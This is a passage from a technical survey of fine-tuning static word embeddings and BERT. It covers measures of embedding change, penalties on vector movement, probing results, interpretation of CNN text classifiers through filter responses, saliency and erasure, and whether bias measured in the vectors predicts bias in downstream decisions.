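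The remaining tests need no human ratings, because they compare the two embedding tables directly. The simplest test measures how far each word moved, as a straight-line distance or a change in angle. Comparing vectors from two separate training runs requires first rotating one table to match the other as closely as possible, because the axes are arbitrary. Fine-tuned vectors don't need this because they share their axes with the originals. Distance doesn't show what the change did to a word's meaning. If all the words for colours move far together, their relations to one another stay the same.

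Comparing similarity matrices avoids this. The pairwise inner product (PIP) loss, for example, is

‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖,

where X and Y are the tables before and after training, each entry of XXᵀ is the dot product of two words' vectors, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. After one pass in the example, all four dot products among "good" and "bad" have changed by 0.32, so the PIP loss is 0.64. Long vectors have large dot products, so they dominate the result. An alternative is to compute the cosine similarity of every pair in each table and correlate the two sets of numbers. Either way, one number stands for millions of pairs, most of them unrelated words such as "tractor" and "elegant".

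### How much change is normal

A measured change in word vectors is hard to interpret without knowing how much two equally good sets differ. In *Understanding the Downstream Instability of Word Embeddings*, Leszczynski, May and colleagues used CBOW, GloVe and matrix completion to train vectors on two copies of Wikipedia collected about a year apart, each with about 4.5 billion words. They then trained the same classifiers on both sets of vectors, keeping the vectors frozen.

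With 400-number CBOW vectors, a simple sentiment classifier changed its prediction on 6.6% of the SST-2 test sentences, or about 120 of 1,821. With matrix completion, it changed 8.7%. In one case, adding 1% more text to the vectors' training data changed 15% of the predictions. Two classifiers can disagree on many sentences and still be equally accurate. Longer vectors generally gave more stable predictions. In an extra test with fastText's version of skip-gram, more storage per word also reduced disagreement, though the effect of vector length was weaker on SST-2.

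They also asked which measures of change predict disagreement. The table shows the range of rank correlations over five tasks and three kinds of vectors, where 1 would be perfect prediction:

| Measure of change between two tables | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Share of nearest neighbours that differ | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Eigenspace instability | 0.68 | 0.86 |
| Average change in angle, after rotation | 0.10 | 0.70 |
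| PIP loss | −0.40 | 0.66 |

Neighbour overlap, the measure used for the lists in the previous section, did best, while PIP loss was of little use. The pairs of tables differed in vector length and numerical precision, and longer vectors probably raise PIP loss while making predictions more stable.

Eigenspace instability, which Leszczynski and colleagues devised, compares what linear models can do with each table. If P projects any list of word scores onto the lists that a linear model can produce from the first table, and Q does the same for the second, the measure is

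tr[(P + Q − 2QP) S] / tr(S),

where tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix and S describes which patterns of labels are likely. They proved that this equals the expected squared difference between the predictions of two linear regression models, relative to the size of the labels. It is zero whenever one table is an invertible linear transformation of the other. Multiplying the second coordinate of every word by 5.75, for example, lowers the similarity of "good" and "bad" from 0.98 to 0.42, but a linear model can undo it by dividing one weight by 5.75. If "superb" stays behind while the others move, no such correction exists and the measure is above zero.

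These results suggest a baseline for judging the effect of fine-tuning. A researcher can train a second set of vectors on nearly the same text and run each test on both sets. If fine-tuning lowers a score by less than the difference between the two sets' scores, the loss is no larger than the ordinary variation in pre-training. This requires the original corpus and several hours of computing, so people who download their vectors can rarely do it. Comparing two published sets made by the same method is a rougher substitute.

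Fine-tuning the vectors made the sentiment classifier's predictions more stable. Classifiers that started from the two Wikipedia sets disagreed less often than they did with frozen vectors, possibly because training on the same labelled examples pulled both sets of vectors in the same direction.

### Penalising movement

Anyone who needs general vectors for another purpose can simply keep the original file. Protecting meaning in the fine-tuned table matters for the classifier itself, which may later meet unseen words or a different kind of text. Zhang and colleagues tried to do this by giving each word a frozen vector and a trainable change,

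w = w(original) + Δ,

and training the classifier to minimise

task loss + c Σ |Δ(i)|,

where |Δ(i)| is the length of word i's change, the sum runs over all words, and c sets the strength of the penalty. With c = 0 this is ordinary fine-tuning, and a very large c freezes the vectors.

The penalty leaves most word vectors unchanged because it uses the length of the change, not its square. From the first small step away from the original vector, in any direction, the penalty grows by c per unit of distance. A word's vector therefore does not move unless the task's gradient for it has a length greater than c. A squared penalty adds almost nothing near the starting point, so every word with a nonzero gradient moves a little.

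In the example with "good" and "bad", the gradient for each word starts at a length of 0.475, so neither word moves when c = 0.5. When c = 0.1, both move, but "good" stops at a second coordinate of 2.2, where the classifier's error on it has fallen to 0.1. Without the penalty, it would keep moving.

The penalty should be particularly useful against noise in rare words. Take an averaging classifier with 10,000 balanced training texts of 20 words each, a weight vector u of length 1, and c = 0.0001. If the task loss is the average over texts, a word starts to move only if its occurrences under one label outnumber those under the other by more than 40. An actor's surname that occurs once cannot move unless u grows to more than 20 times its length. (Ordinary gradient descent tends to leave such changes hovering near zero instead of exactly at zero.)

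Zhang and colleagues tested the method with 100-number GloVe vectors. For MR they used a network like Kim's, and for a set of film reviews with five grades they used a recurrent network. They also trained models to answer questions about Wikipedia passages (SQuAD) and to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The inference model trained only on fiction, and SNLI, a separate collection, tested it on other text. SQuAD scores are F1 and the rest are accuracies in per cent:

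| Setting | MR | Five grades | SQuAD | Inference, fiction | Inference, SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 78.61 | 68.43 | 74.35 | 69.3 | 57.2 |
| Penalty, c = 0.00001 | 78.71 | 68.96 | 76.31 | 70.9 | 59.7 |
| Penalty, c = 0.0001 | 79.30 | 67.97 | 78.12 | 71.5 | 60.6 |
| Penalty, c = 0.001 | 76.17 | 67.01 | 77.56 | 69.5 | 60.2 |
| Frozen | 76.66 | 66.72 | 77.33 | 69.5 | 59.7 |

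Fine-tuning the vectors beat freezing them by about two points on both sentiment tasks, but freezing did as well or better on question answering and inference. The penalty's largest gains over ordinary fine-tuning were also on those last two tasks, at 3.8 points on SQuAD and 3.4 on SNLI. A penalty of 0.0001 gave the best result on every task except the five-grade reviews, where it did slightly worse than no penalty.

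The gain on MR, 0.69 points over ordinary fine-tuning, is less convincing. Zhang and colleagues reported one figure per setting, without repeated runs. If they tested on a tenth of MR, as is usual, the gain amounts to about seven more sentences classified correctly, and the standard error of each accuracy is about 1.2 points. The best value of c also differed between tasks, so their claim that the method always performs better depends partly on choosing the best of three settings for each task.

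### What happened to general meaning

Zhang and colleagues then tested the question-answering model's vectors with QVEC and 13 sets of similarity ratings. They tested this model rather than a sentiment classifier because sentiment analysis had changed fewer words and its effects were harder to see.

| Test | Original GloVe | Change after ordinary fine-tuning | Change with penalty, c = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
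| QVEC | 0.37536 | −0.00269 | +0.00007 |
| WordSim353 | 0.555 | −0.010 | +0.008 |
| WordSim353, similar pairs | 0.657 | +0.002 | +0.010 |
| WordSim353, related pairs | 0.495 | −0.010 | +0.011 |
| MC-30 | 0.776 | −0.012 | +0.007 |
| RG-65 | 0.741 | −0.005 | −0.001 |
| Rare Words | 0.391 | −0.014 | +0.001 |
| MEN | 0.702 | +0.001 | +0.001 |
| MTurk-287 | 0.632 | −0.007 | +0.003 |
| MTurk-771 | 0.574 | +0.003 | +0.002 |
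| YP-130 (verbs) | 0.460 | +0.015 | +0.007 |
| SimLex | 0.292 | +0.012 | +0.003 |
| Verb-143 | 0.302 | +0.003 | +0.013 |
| SimVerb-3500 | 0.169 | +0.007 | +0.002 |

Ordinary fine-tuning lowered QVEC from 0.37536 to 0.37267, a loss of 0.7%. It raised seven similarity scores and lowered six, and no score changed by more than 0.015. With the penalty, twelve scores rose and one fell by 0.001. Zhang and colleagues concluded that ordinary fine-tuning loses some meaning while adding some, and that fine-tuning with the penalty adds meaning without losing any.

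The pattern fits that interpretation, but the differences are too small to establish it. In a set of 30 pairs, moving one pair seven places up the ranking can shift the correlation by 0.012, which is the whole change on MC-30. Two of the 13 sets are subsets of WordSim353, so the sets are not independent. Without a second training run of GloVe for comparison, it is unclear whether a change of 0.01 exceeds ordinary variation between runs.

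A QVEC score of 0.375 must come from QVEC-CCA or some normalised version. A plain QVEC score is a sum over dimensions, and even 100 random dimensions would add up to roughly 3 because QVEC uses the best match for each.

Ordinary fine-tuning raised scores on all three sets of verb pairs, on SimLex and on the similar pairs of WordSim353, but lowered them on WordSim353's related pairs. This may be a real pattern, since answering questions may require a model to tell similar words from merely related ones. For example, a passage about a hospital will mention doctors and nurses, but only one of them answers "Who performed the operation?".

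### Why averages hide large changes

Although these scores changed little, some words' vectors may have changed a lot. An average over a vocabulary hardly changes if training leaves most of the words almost untouched. For example, if 100 of 16,000 words lose all ten of their original neighbours and the others keep theirs, the average overlap is still 0.994.

Similarity tests dilute changes in the same way. If training completely randomizes the similarities of k out of n word pairs, the correlation falls on average by about k/n of its value. SimLex has 999 pairs, so randomizing five of them would lower the original score from 0.292 to about 0.291, even if those five pairs contained every word that matters to the classifier.

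In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the tests hardly covered the words that changed most. Of the 18 words they list that moved furthest in question answering, only "called", "call" and "occupation" are typical verbs or nouns. The others include "why", "another", "whose", "if" and "because". QVEC's main table excludes such words by design, and similarity ratings mostly concern nouns, verbs and adjectives. The neighbours of "not" also changed greatly in this model, and neither kind of test would detect that change.

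A better procedure is to split each test into three groups: pairs in which both words occur in the task's training data, pairs in which only one does, and pairs in which neither does. Fine-tuning cannot change the last group, so including it dilutes the result. Pairs with one trained word are the most sensitive to the mismatch between moved and unmoved vectors. It also helps to report the 95th and 99th percentiles of distance moved as well as the mean, and to check which words moved farthest.

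### Other protections

A **squared pull towards the starting values** is the closest alternative to the length penalty. It adds c Σ |Δ(i)|² to the loss and works like weight decay, except that it shrinks vectors towards their original positions instead of zero. If the task applies a steady gradient of length g to a word's vector, the vector settles at a distance of g/(2c) from its starting position. Doubling the gradient doubles the distance, and any word with a nonzero gradient moves. The squared pull limits large movements well but allows many small ones, including the noise in rare words.

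**Staged unfreezing** keeps the word vectors frozen until the rest of the network has learned something, then trains everything together, usually at a lower learning rate. The later layers start with random weights, and these weights determine the direction in which each word's vector moves, so training the vectors from the start would first push them in arbitrary directions. Staged unfreezing avoids this early damage, but it doesn't limit how far the vectors move afterwards, which depends on the learning rate and on when training stops.

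**Retrofitting** uses a thesaurus to move each word's vector closer to those of its synonyms while keeping it close to the original. In the usual version, a program repeatedly replaces each vector with the average of the word's original vector and the mean of its synonyms' current vectors. This can be done before or after task training. Retrofitting does more to add information missing from the corpus than to protect the meaning learned from it, and the gain can be large. When Vulić and colleagues changed skip-gram vectors in a similar way, the SimLex score rose by more than twenty times the largest change in Zhang and colleagues' SimLex scores, but the resource contained the tested words, so the comparison favors Vulić and colleagues' method.

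A thesaurus covers only some words and doesn't show how a particular group of writers uses them. Al-Khatib and El-Beltagy (2019), in *A Simple and Effective Approach for Fine Tuning Pre-trained Word Embeddings*, describe an earlier method that avoids the first problem by using spelling rules. If one English word is another plus "ing", "ed" or "s", as with "playing" and "play", the method moves their vectors closer together.

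**Further unsupervised training** continues word2vec on unlabelled text from the task's domain, such as film reviews without grades. "Sick" can then move towards words of praise because of the words around it. This training will not separate "good" from "bad", which still share most of their contexts. Words that don't occur in the new text stay where they were, so the mismatch with unseen words returns in a milder form. Downloaded skip-gram vectors also usually come without their output vectors, so the program has to start those from scratch, and its first updates pull the input vectors towards untrained targets.

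Al-Khatib and El-Beltagy's method resembles CBOW, but it predicts each word from both the surrounding words and a vector for the text's class. They start from pre-trained vectors and give missing words random ones. They train for ten passes, which they chose as enough to adapt the vectors without changing them too much, and then discard the class vectors. Results improved considerably in most of their tests on three Arabic and two English data sets. Training the vectors to predict ordinary text from surrounding words should help to preserve their general meaning, but it does not really protect it, and they warn that vectors adapted to one domain may not suit another.

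Two-channel networks, which keep a frozen copy of the vectors beside the fine-tuned one, and mappers for unseen words each address part of the same problem. No study has compared all these methods on the same skip-gram vectors and task. For a text classifier, the length penalty has the best direct evidence, and early stopping with a low learning rate is the easiest to try first.

### Fine-tuned transformers

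Much of the recent research on what fine-tuning preserves concerns transformers. It mostly measures activations, the lists of numbers that a model computes for each word at each layer. Activations depend on the rest of the sentence and word2vec vectors don't, so the results don't transfer directly to word vectors.

Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues (2020), in *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?*, fine-tuned BERT separately for inference between sentences (MNLI), question answering (SQuAD) and dependency parsing. They then trained probes on the frozen models. The table gives F1 for the original BERT and the change in points for each alternative:

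| Property | BERT | Embedding layer only | Random weights | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −13.6 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
| Phrase type | 84.4 | −24.1 | −12.9 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Who did what to whom | 92.9 | −13.6 | −15.0 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Which words refer to the same thing | 95.7 | −5.8 | −6.2 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
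| Relations between things | 79.5 | −20.7 | −40.5 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Fine-tuning lowered scores by at most 2.9 points, far less than replacing BERT's weights with random ones did. Scores varied by about 0.7 points between repeated fine-tuning runs, so many of the small losses could be due to chance. Merchant and colleagues concluded that BERT had not forgotten its linguistic knowledge. They added that fine-tuned models often rely on shortcuts, such as the words two sentences share, so the knowledge may be present but unused.

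The researchers also measured the cosine similarities between 5,000 tokens before and after fine-tuning and correlated the two sets. The layers near the input barely changed, and most of the change was in the top few. The models' representations changed more for text like their training data than for ordinary Wikipedia sentences. Accuracy on MNLI hardly fell when the researchers froze the embedding layer and most of the layers above it, as long as they didn't freeze the last two.

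BERT has twelve layers between its embeddings and its output, and most of the adaptation to a new task can happen in the top ones. Kim's network has only the filters and the output layer above its embeddings, and the embeddings hold most of its weights. The word vectors of a small classifier may therefore be less stable during fine-tuning than BERT's lower layers.

Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, studied how fine-tuning moves groups of activations that share a label. It pushed groups with different labels apart, even when a straight boundary could already separate them. To see whether fine-tuning preserved the overall layout, they measured the distances between all pairs of groups before and after, and correlated the two sets. The correlation stayed above 0.5 in the higher layers, which they called surprisingly high, and they concluded that fine-tuning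 largely preserves the original structure. That conclusion is generous, since a correlation of 0.5 accounts for only a quarter of the variation in the distances, and the measure does not capture changes within groups.

Their most useful experiment tested BERT on one task after fine-tuning it on another. A probe identified the function of prepositions, such as whether "at" marks a place or a time, with 87.75% accuracy on the original BERT. Accuracy was 88.53% after fine-tuning on a closely related task, and 83.24% after fine-tuning on part-of-speech tagging instead. The tagging run also moved all 40 groups of prepositions closer to their nearest neighbouring group. Tagging requires only recognising that a word is a preposition, so training had blurred the differences between prepositions. Sentiment training could blur the difference between "boring" and "horrible" for the same reason.

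Two studies from 2026 disagree about how far fine-tuning moves activations. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, trained small transformers from scratch and fine-tuned them to answer questions about who did what in a sentence. They compared activations with centred kernel alignment, a similarity measure that is 1 when two sets of activations have the same structure. The similarity stayed high in the early layers and fell to between 0.25 and 0.49 in the deepest. Their models had at most 57 million weights outside the embedding layer.

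Their probes also illustrate how trainable word vectors can make test results harder to interpret. In the main test, they froze the transformer but let the token vectors change, because the model had never seen the separator token used that way. The probe scored 36 to 45 F1, compared with 24 to 26 for a transformer with random weights. But part of the score could come from what the token vectors learned during the test, so the researchers also ran probes on the untouched model.

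In *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, Chopra (2026) found that fine-tuning changed a model's activations much less than the features extracted from them. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, a small Google language model, on 2,000 MNLI examples. Activations in a late layer still had an average cosine similarity of 0.960 to the originals. Chopra then passed both sets of activations through a sparse autoencoder, a network trained on the original model that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a dictionary of 262,144, many of which have a recognisable meaning. The similarity between the two sets of features was only 0.557.

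The contrast arises partly because vectors with a cosine near 1 can still differ noticeably. A cosine of 0.960 corresponds to an angle of 16 degrees, and two vectors of equal length at that angle differ by 28% of that length. The autoencoder also sets a feature to zero when it falls below a threshold, so a small shift in an activation can switch features on or off.

In an earlier layer, a single direction accounted for 79% of the variation in how MNLI training had changed the activations. The averaging classifier similarly moves every word vector along one line and leaves the other 299 directions unchanged. In both cases, a measure that averages over all directions will understate the change in the direction the task uses.

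## What fine-tuned word vectors reveal about a classifier

Tests of general meaning examine word vectors on their own. Many people who look at fine-tuned vectors want to learn something else, namely how the classifier reaches its decisions. If "boring" has moved next to "dull" and "lame", it is tempting to conclude that the classifier relies on this likeness, and that the likeness explains why a particular review came out negative. These are further claims, and each needs its own evidence:

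| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The vectors hold readable meaning | Neighbour lists, similarity scores or probes that do better than the same tests on random vectors |
| The classifier uses that meaning | Predictions that change when someone alters or removes the meaning and leaves everything else alone |
| The meaning explains a given decision | Changes to that one text that have the effect the explanation predicts |

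A classifier can ignore meaning that its vectors encode. In the two-coordinate example, the weight vector u = (0, 1) gives the first coordinate no influence on the score, whatever that coordinate encodes about the words. A classifier can also work with vectors that encode no meaning, as taggers on frozen random vectors do. A classifier that generally relies on words like "boring" may still get one review right because of a director's name.

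### The same classifier with different neighbours

The first layer of a small text classifier usually does only one thing with a word vector v, which is to take its dot product with weight vectors w. Suppose someone multiplies every word vector by an invertible matrix A (one that another matrix, A⁻¹, can undo) and every weight vector by the transpose of A⁻¹, written A⁻ᵀ. The dot products stay the same:

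(A⁻ᵀ w) · (A v) = wᵀ A⁻¹ A v = w · v.

All later layers then receive the same numbers for every possible text, so the classifier always makes the same prediction. In Kim's network, the weight vectors are the 1,200 pieces of the filters, one for each position in each filter.

The angles between word vectors do change. The first row of this table shows "good" and "bad" after one pass of training. The other rows multiply one coordinate by ten and adjust u to match:

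| A | "good" | "bad" | u | Scores | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0.9, 0.575) | (0.9, −0.575) | (0, 1) | ±0.575 | 0.42 |
| diag(10, 1) | (9, 0.575) | (9, −0.575) | (0, 1) | ±0.575 | 0.99 |
| diag(1, 10) | (0.9, 5.75) | (0.9, −5.75) | (0, 0.1) | ±0.575 | −0.95 |

All three rows describe the same classifier, but a reader would conclude from the second that training had barely separated the two words, and from the third that it had made them near-opposites. Neighbour lists alone are therefore not enough to tell whether a classifier treats two words alike.

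Pre-training leaves the same freedom, as Carrington, Bharath and Preston (2019) point out in *Invariance and identifiability issues for word embeddings*. The objectives of word2vec and GloVe depend on the word and context vectors only through their products, so multiplying the word vectors by an invertible matrix A and the context vectors by A⁻ᵀ gives an equally good solution. Rotating all the vectors or stretching them equally preserves cosine similarity, but other choices of A generally don't. For vectors of 300 numbers, those other choices have 45,149 degrees of freedom. Carrington and colleagues suggest that one set of vectors may score higher than another on similarity tests largely because of which solution training happened to reach.

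*Posterior Sampling of Probabilistic Word Embeddings* (2025) makes the same argument for skip-gram with negative sampling. It removes the ambiguity by fixing as many context vectors as the embedding has dimensions, so that the remaining values can be compared directly.

Where training starts affects A, and therefore the final geometry, because gradient descent behaves differently in equivalent versions of a classifier. In the third row of the table, u is a tenth as long as in the first, so the next update would move "good" only a tenth as far. That movement would change the score by only a hundredth as much, because it is multiplied by the shorter u.

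A pre-trained start makes one geometry likelier, because similar words begin close together and fine-tuning moves most of them a limited distance. The first layer's random starting weights also favour no direction. If each weight has variance s², the expected squared difference between a filter piece's responses to words a and b is

s² |v(a) − v(b)|².

At the start of training, the classifier's filters respond similarly to words with nearby vectors. Training changes the filters' weights as well as the vectors, and by the end the filters respond strongly along some directions and weakly along others, whereas cosine similarity counts every direction equally. If a word's neighbours still make sense after fine-tuning, they may be left over from pre-training.

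### Comparing words by the first layer's responses

One remedy is to compare words by the dot products of their vectors with all the first layer's weight vectors, because A cannot change these products. In Kim's network, this gives a list of 1,200 numbers for each word. If two words have nearly the same list, the classifier treats them nearly alike, whatever their cosine similarity. The example has only one weight vector, and its dot products with "good" and "bad" are 0.575 and −0.575 in every row.

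These lists have an ambiguity of their own. Kim's filters set negative values to zero and leave positive ones unchanged, so doubling a filter's weights and constant while halving its output weight doubles its responses without affecting predictions. Multiplying each response by the filter's output weight removes this ambiguity and reduces the influence of filters that hardly affect the result.

Jacovi, Sar Shalom and Goldberg (2018), in *Understanding Convolutional Neural Networks for Text Classification*, used such responses to analyse networks much like Kim's. They started from GloVe vectors of 50 numbers each and fine-tuned them on the MR film reviews, on 200,000 electronics reviews and on 560,000 Yelp reviews. A filter's value for a window is the sum of one response per word. In the electronics network, for example, "poorly designed junk" gave one filter a value of 7.31, of which 5.47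 came from "poorly", 0.97 from "designed" and 0.87 from "junk".

The responses also show how a filter handles negation, which a neighbour list cannot show. Another filter had a value of 9.50 for "is extremely useful", including a response of 3.24 to "extremely" in the middle position. Replacing "extremely" with "not", whose response there was −3.40, lowered the total to 2.86. A large negative response can offset praise elsewhere in the window. The effect depends on position, because each position has its own weights.

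Ranking single words by response can still mislead. The seven words with the highest responses in the last position of one filter included "invaluable", "perfect" and "pleasant", but also "cm" and "england". Jacovi and colleagues explain that a word can have a high response by accident if it rarely occurs beside words that suit the other positions. Windows containing it then hardly ever score highest, so its response doesn't matter and is essentially random. On average, the best window in real text scored 30% below the best combination of words chosen separately for each position.

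### Reading the windows that excite each filter

Looking at windows from real text avoids most of these accidents. Lebret and Collobert ranked the filters of their IMDB network by output weight and found the five-word windows that produced the highest filter values. The sign of the weight shows whether a filter counts towards a positive or a negative review. One strongly negative filter responded most to "it was pointless and boring", "film are awful and embarrassing" and a passage with "unfunny" twice. A positive one responded to "a truly excellent film" and "both really just wonderful".

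These windows are better evidence of what the classifier uses than the neighbours of "boring" are. The negative filter gives high values to several different faults, so at least this part of the network treats them alike. But the published list shows only the extremes, because it gives the top three windows for just three positive and three negative filters out of 1,000.

Looking only at a filter's top windows can miss some of the phrases it detects. In Jacovi and colleagues' Yelp network, one filter responded to phrases such as "am so grateful" and, less often, to phrases such as "go wrong when". The second group sounds negative but fits a positive filter, because Yelp reviewers mostly write that you "can't go wrong" with something. Sorting the windows by which positions had high responses separated the two groups, which made up 83% and 17% of the windows.

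Another difficulty is that max pooling always selects a window, even if nothing in the text suits the filter. In a small network with ten filters, six of them negative, a favourable product review still produced six "negative" windows. One was "looking and offers". To remove such accidental choices, Jacovi and colleagues gave each filter a threshold. For a threshold t they computed the purity,

(values of at least t where the network predicted the filter's class) / (all values of at least t),

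and chose the lowest t with a purity of 0.75. They then set every value below its filter's threshold to zero and ran the network again. This discarded about 44% of the pooled values on MR, and accuracy rose slightly.

The result comes from changing the inputs to the network's output layer and checking the predictions, so it is evidence about what the network uses. A good explanation of a decision can therefore leave out nearly half of the selected windows. The remaining windows may still matter for a different reason than a reader would guess.

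### Gradient attributions

Attribution methods estimate how much each word contributed to one decision. In a well-known early version, Li, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*, approximated the score S of a class near a word vector e by a straight line,

S(e) ≈ g · e + b, where g = ∂S/∂e.

Saliency here is the absolute size of each entry of g. For the sentence "I hate the movie", three recurrent networks trained on film-review sentences all gave "hate" high saliency. The best of them, which processes the text in both directions, gave the other words almost none.

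Gradient size measures how much the score would change if a word's vector moved, but not where the vector is. This serious weakness is easiest to see in the averaging classifier, where the derivative of the score with respect to every word occurrence is u/n, so "hate" and "the" get identical saliency. Gradient size also depends on A, since changing the coordinates changes the length of g.

The product g · v avoids both problems. In the averaging classifier, it equals u · v/n, which is the word's exact contribution. These contributions add up to the score. Multiplying v by A and g by A⁻ᵀ leaves the product unchanged. In a network like Kim's, each winning window contributes the filter's responses to its words, multiplied by the filter's output weight. This may be why *Analyzing and Interpreting Convolutional Neural Networks in NLP* (2018), which describes words by their filter responses, reports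 results similar to those of gradient saliency.

In recurrent networks, even a good local approximation can miss words that matter to the classification. Li, Chen and colleagues gave their simplest network the sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting". Saliency was high only in the second clause, which the network confidently labelled positive when given that clause alone. Yet it correctly classified the whole sentence as very negative, so it must have relied on the first clause. They concluded that first derivatives may be too rough a guide for strongly non-linear models. An attribution is therefore a hypothesis about a decision, and testing it still requires changing the text.

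### Removing and swapping words

The simplest such test is to remove a word and run the classifier again. The result can differ from the attribution because another window may replace the one that lost a word. In the toy filter described earlier, "good film" has a value of 1.2, and "good" accounts for 1.3 of the sum before the filter subtracts its constant of 1. Deleting "good" from "good film bad plot" makes "bad plot" the winning window with a value of 0.9, so the filter's value falls by only 0.3.

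Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, applied removal to recurrent networks trained on SST with five sentiment grades. Their importance score for a word is, in effect,

(loss without the word − loss with it) / loss with it,

averaged over the test texts that contain it. (Their printed formula has the opposite sign to their results.) The loss is −log p for the correct label. The most important words for their best network were "masterpiece", at 104, "sweetest", at 47, and "dreadful", at 44.

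The ranking favours words in texts that the network already classified with great confidence. If the probability of the correct label falls from 99% to 37%, the score is about 98, but the same increase in loss from a starting probability of 60% gives a score of only 1.9. The plain difference in loss would be easier to interpret.

Negative scores are more useful, because they identify words that pushed the network toward the wrong answer. Removing "skip" from "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" cut the loss by 83%. "Skip" is usually negative in film reviews, but this reviewer was recommending the film. Removing "bonehead" from "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer" had a similar effect. These cases are consistent with a network that learned a typical sentiment for each word and failed to adjust it to the sentence. However, removing a word doesn't show whether the error arose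 in the word vector or in a later layer.

Removing one word at a time also misses redundancy. If a review contains both "superb" and "excellent", either may be enough, so removing only one changes little. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky therefore looked for the smallest set of words whose removal changes the label. A text of 120 words has about 10³⁶ possible sets, so they trained a second network to choose which words to remove. They rewarded it for changing the label, and the reward was larger when it removed fewer words. On hotel reviews, the network often removed phrases about the aspect being rated, such as service or location. For one of the two classifiers, it also sometimes removed passages about other aspects, which suggests that this classifier confused them.

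Deleting words can leave ungrammatical text unlike anything in the training data, and swapping words avoids much of this problem. To test whether a classifier distinguishes kinds of fault, one could replace "boring" with "horrible" in several hundred reviews and measure how much the predictions change. Swaps between neutral words of similar frequency would give a baseline.

Replacing a word with one that appears in no labelled example is an especially direct test of whether the classifier uses pre-trained meaning. "Superb" is such a word. If the prediction stays positive when "superb" replaces "good", but not when an unseen neutral word does, the difference can only come from the pre-trained vectors. The fine-tuned classifier in the two-coordinate example would do poorly on this test, because training moved the vector for "good" but not the one for "superb".

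### Erasing a direction and retraining

Swaps test whole words, while erasure can test one property across the vocabulary. If d is a direction of length 1 that corresponds to the property, each vector becomes

v − (v · d) d.

The direction to erase, d, can come from a probe or from the difference between the average vectors of two word lists. Either way, d should come from data other than the classifier's, because erasing u from the averaging classifier would set every score to zero without showing what u means. Erasing the same number of random directions provides a control.

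Li, Monroe and Jurafsky erased single coordinates, the simplest kind of direction. They trained networks on 50-number GloVe and word2vec vectors for eight tasks, such as tagging parts of speech and predicting a word's sentiment, but didn't state which word2vec method they used. With GloVe, the networks relied mainly on coordinate 31 in almost every task. When the researchers removed it and trained the networks again, the networks relied mainly on coordinate 26. They spread their reliance over most of the other coordinates only after the researchers removed both.

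| GloVe coordinates removed before training | Part-of-speech accuracy | Name-tagging accuracy | Error in predicting word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.2% | 95.4% | 0.349 |
| 31 | 91.5% | 95.4% | 0.355 |
| 31 and 26 | 91.4% | 95.9% | 0.413 |

Both coordinates were correlated with word frequency. The original networks relied on them heavily, yet networks retrained without them tagged just as well. The paper's conclusion that performance doesn't drop holds for tagging but not for predicting word frequency, where the error rose by 18%.

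Erasing a property without retraining shows whether this classifier depends on it. Retraining after the erasure tests whether the task needs that property or the remaining numbers contain a substitute. Someone who ran only the retraining experiment might wrongly conclude that the original network had ignored coordinate 31.

The word2vec vectors had no coordinate strongly tied to frequency. The team suggested that this was because word2vec discards many occurrences of frequent words. Looking at coordinates one by one can't rule out a frequency direction, because rotating the vectors would spread a property over many coordinates without removing it. But the networks were much worse at predicting frequency from word2vec, with an error of 1.059.

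### Bias in the vectors and bias in decisions

Research on social bias offers the most direct test of whether a pattern in word vectors predicts what a classifier does. The usual measure of bias in vectors, the Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT), is based on cosine similarity. It gives each word w the association

s(w) = mean cos(w, a) − mean cos(w, b),

where a runs over, say, male words and b over female ones. It then compares the average association of two groups of words, such as those for mathematics and those for the arts, and divides the difference by the standard deviation.

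Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether this score predicts bias in systems built on the vectors. To get a range of scores, they made skip-gram and fastText vectors more or less biased, either by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors. With the vectors frozen, they then trained hundreds of models, some to work out whom a pronoun refers to (coreference resolution) and others to detect hate speech with Kim's network.

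The two kinds of bias did not correlate consistently across tasks and settings. In coreference resolution, they correlated moderately when the model used skip-gram vectors but not when it used fastText. For English hate speech, they showed no overall correlation. The direction of bias could also depend on the type of vector. Before any changes to the vectors, precision (the share of flagged tweets that were hateful) was 10 points higher for tweets aimed at men than for those aimed at women with fastText, but 4 points lower with skip-gram.

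Part of the problem was that the tests measured different biases. WEAT's word lists link gender to school subjects, for example, while the coreference test links it to jobs. Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, repeated the experiment in English with word lists taken from the data for each task. They generated 45 sets of vectors with different amounts of bias. These are the ranges of rank correlation between WEAT and the bias of the trained systems, over both types of vector and three measures of performance:

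| Task | Standard word lists | Matched word lists |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, gender | −0.22 to 0.11 | 0.83 to 0.91 |
| Hate speech, gender | −0.25 to 0.24 | −0.14 to 0.33 |
| Hate speech, race | −0.17 to 0.08 | −0.23 to 0.24 |

Matching the lists changed the result completely for coreference but hardly at all for hate speech. Katô and Miyao suggest this is because the coreference test depends directly on which job the system links to which pronoun, whereas a tweet can contain a hateful word without being hate speech. The labelled tweets may be another source of bias. If they associate a group with hate, the network can learn that association even when it starts from unbiased vectors.

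A low WEAT score for the vectors doesn't guarantee fair decisions, even in the favourable case. At a score of zero, the coreference system's F1 was still about 0.1 higher on sentences that fitted the stereotypes than on those that didn't.

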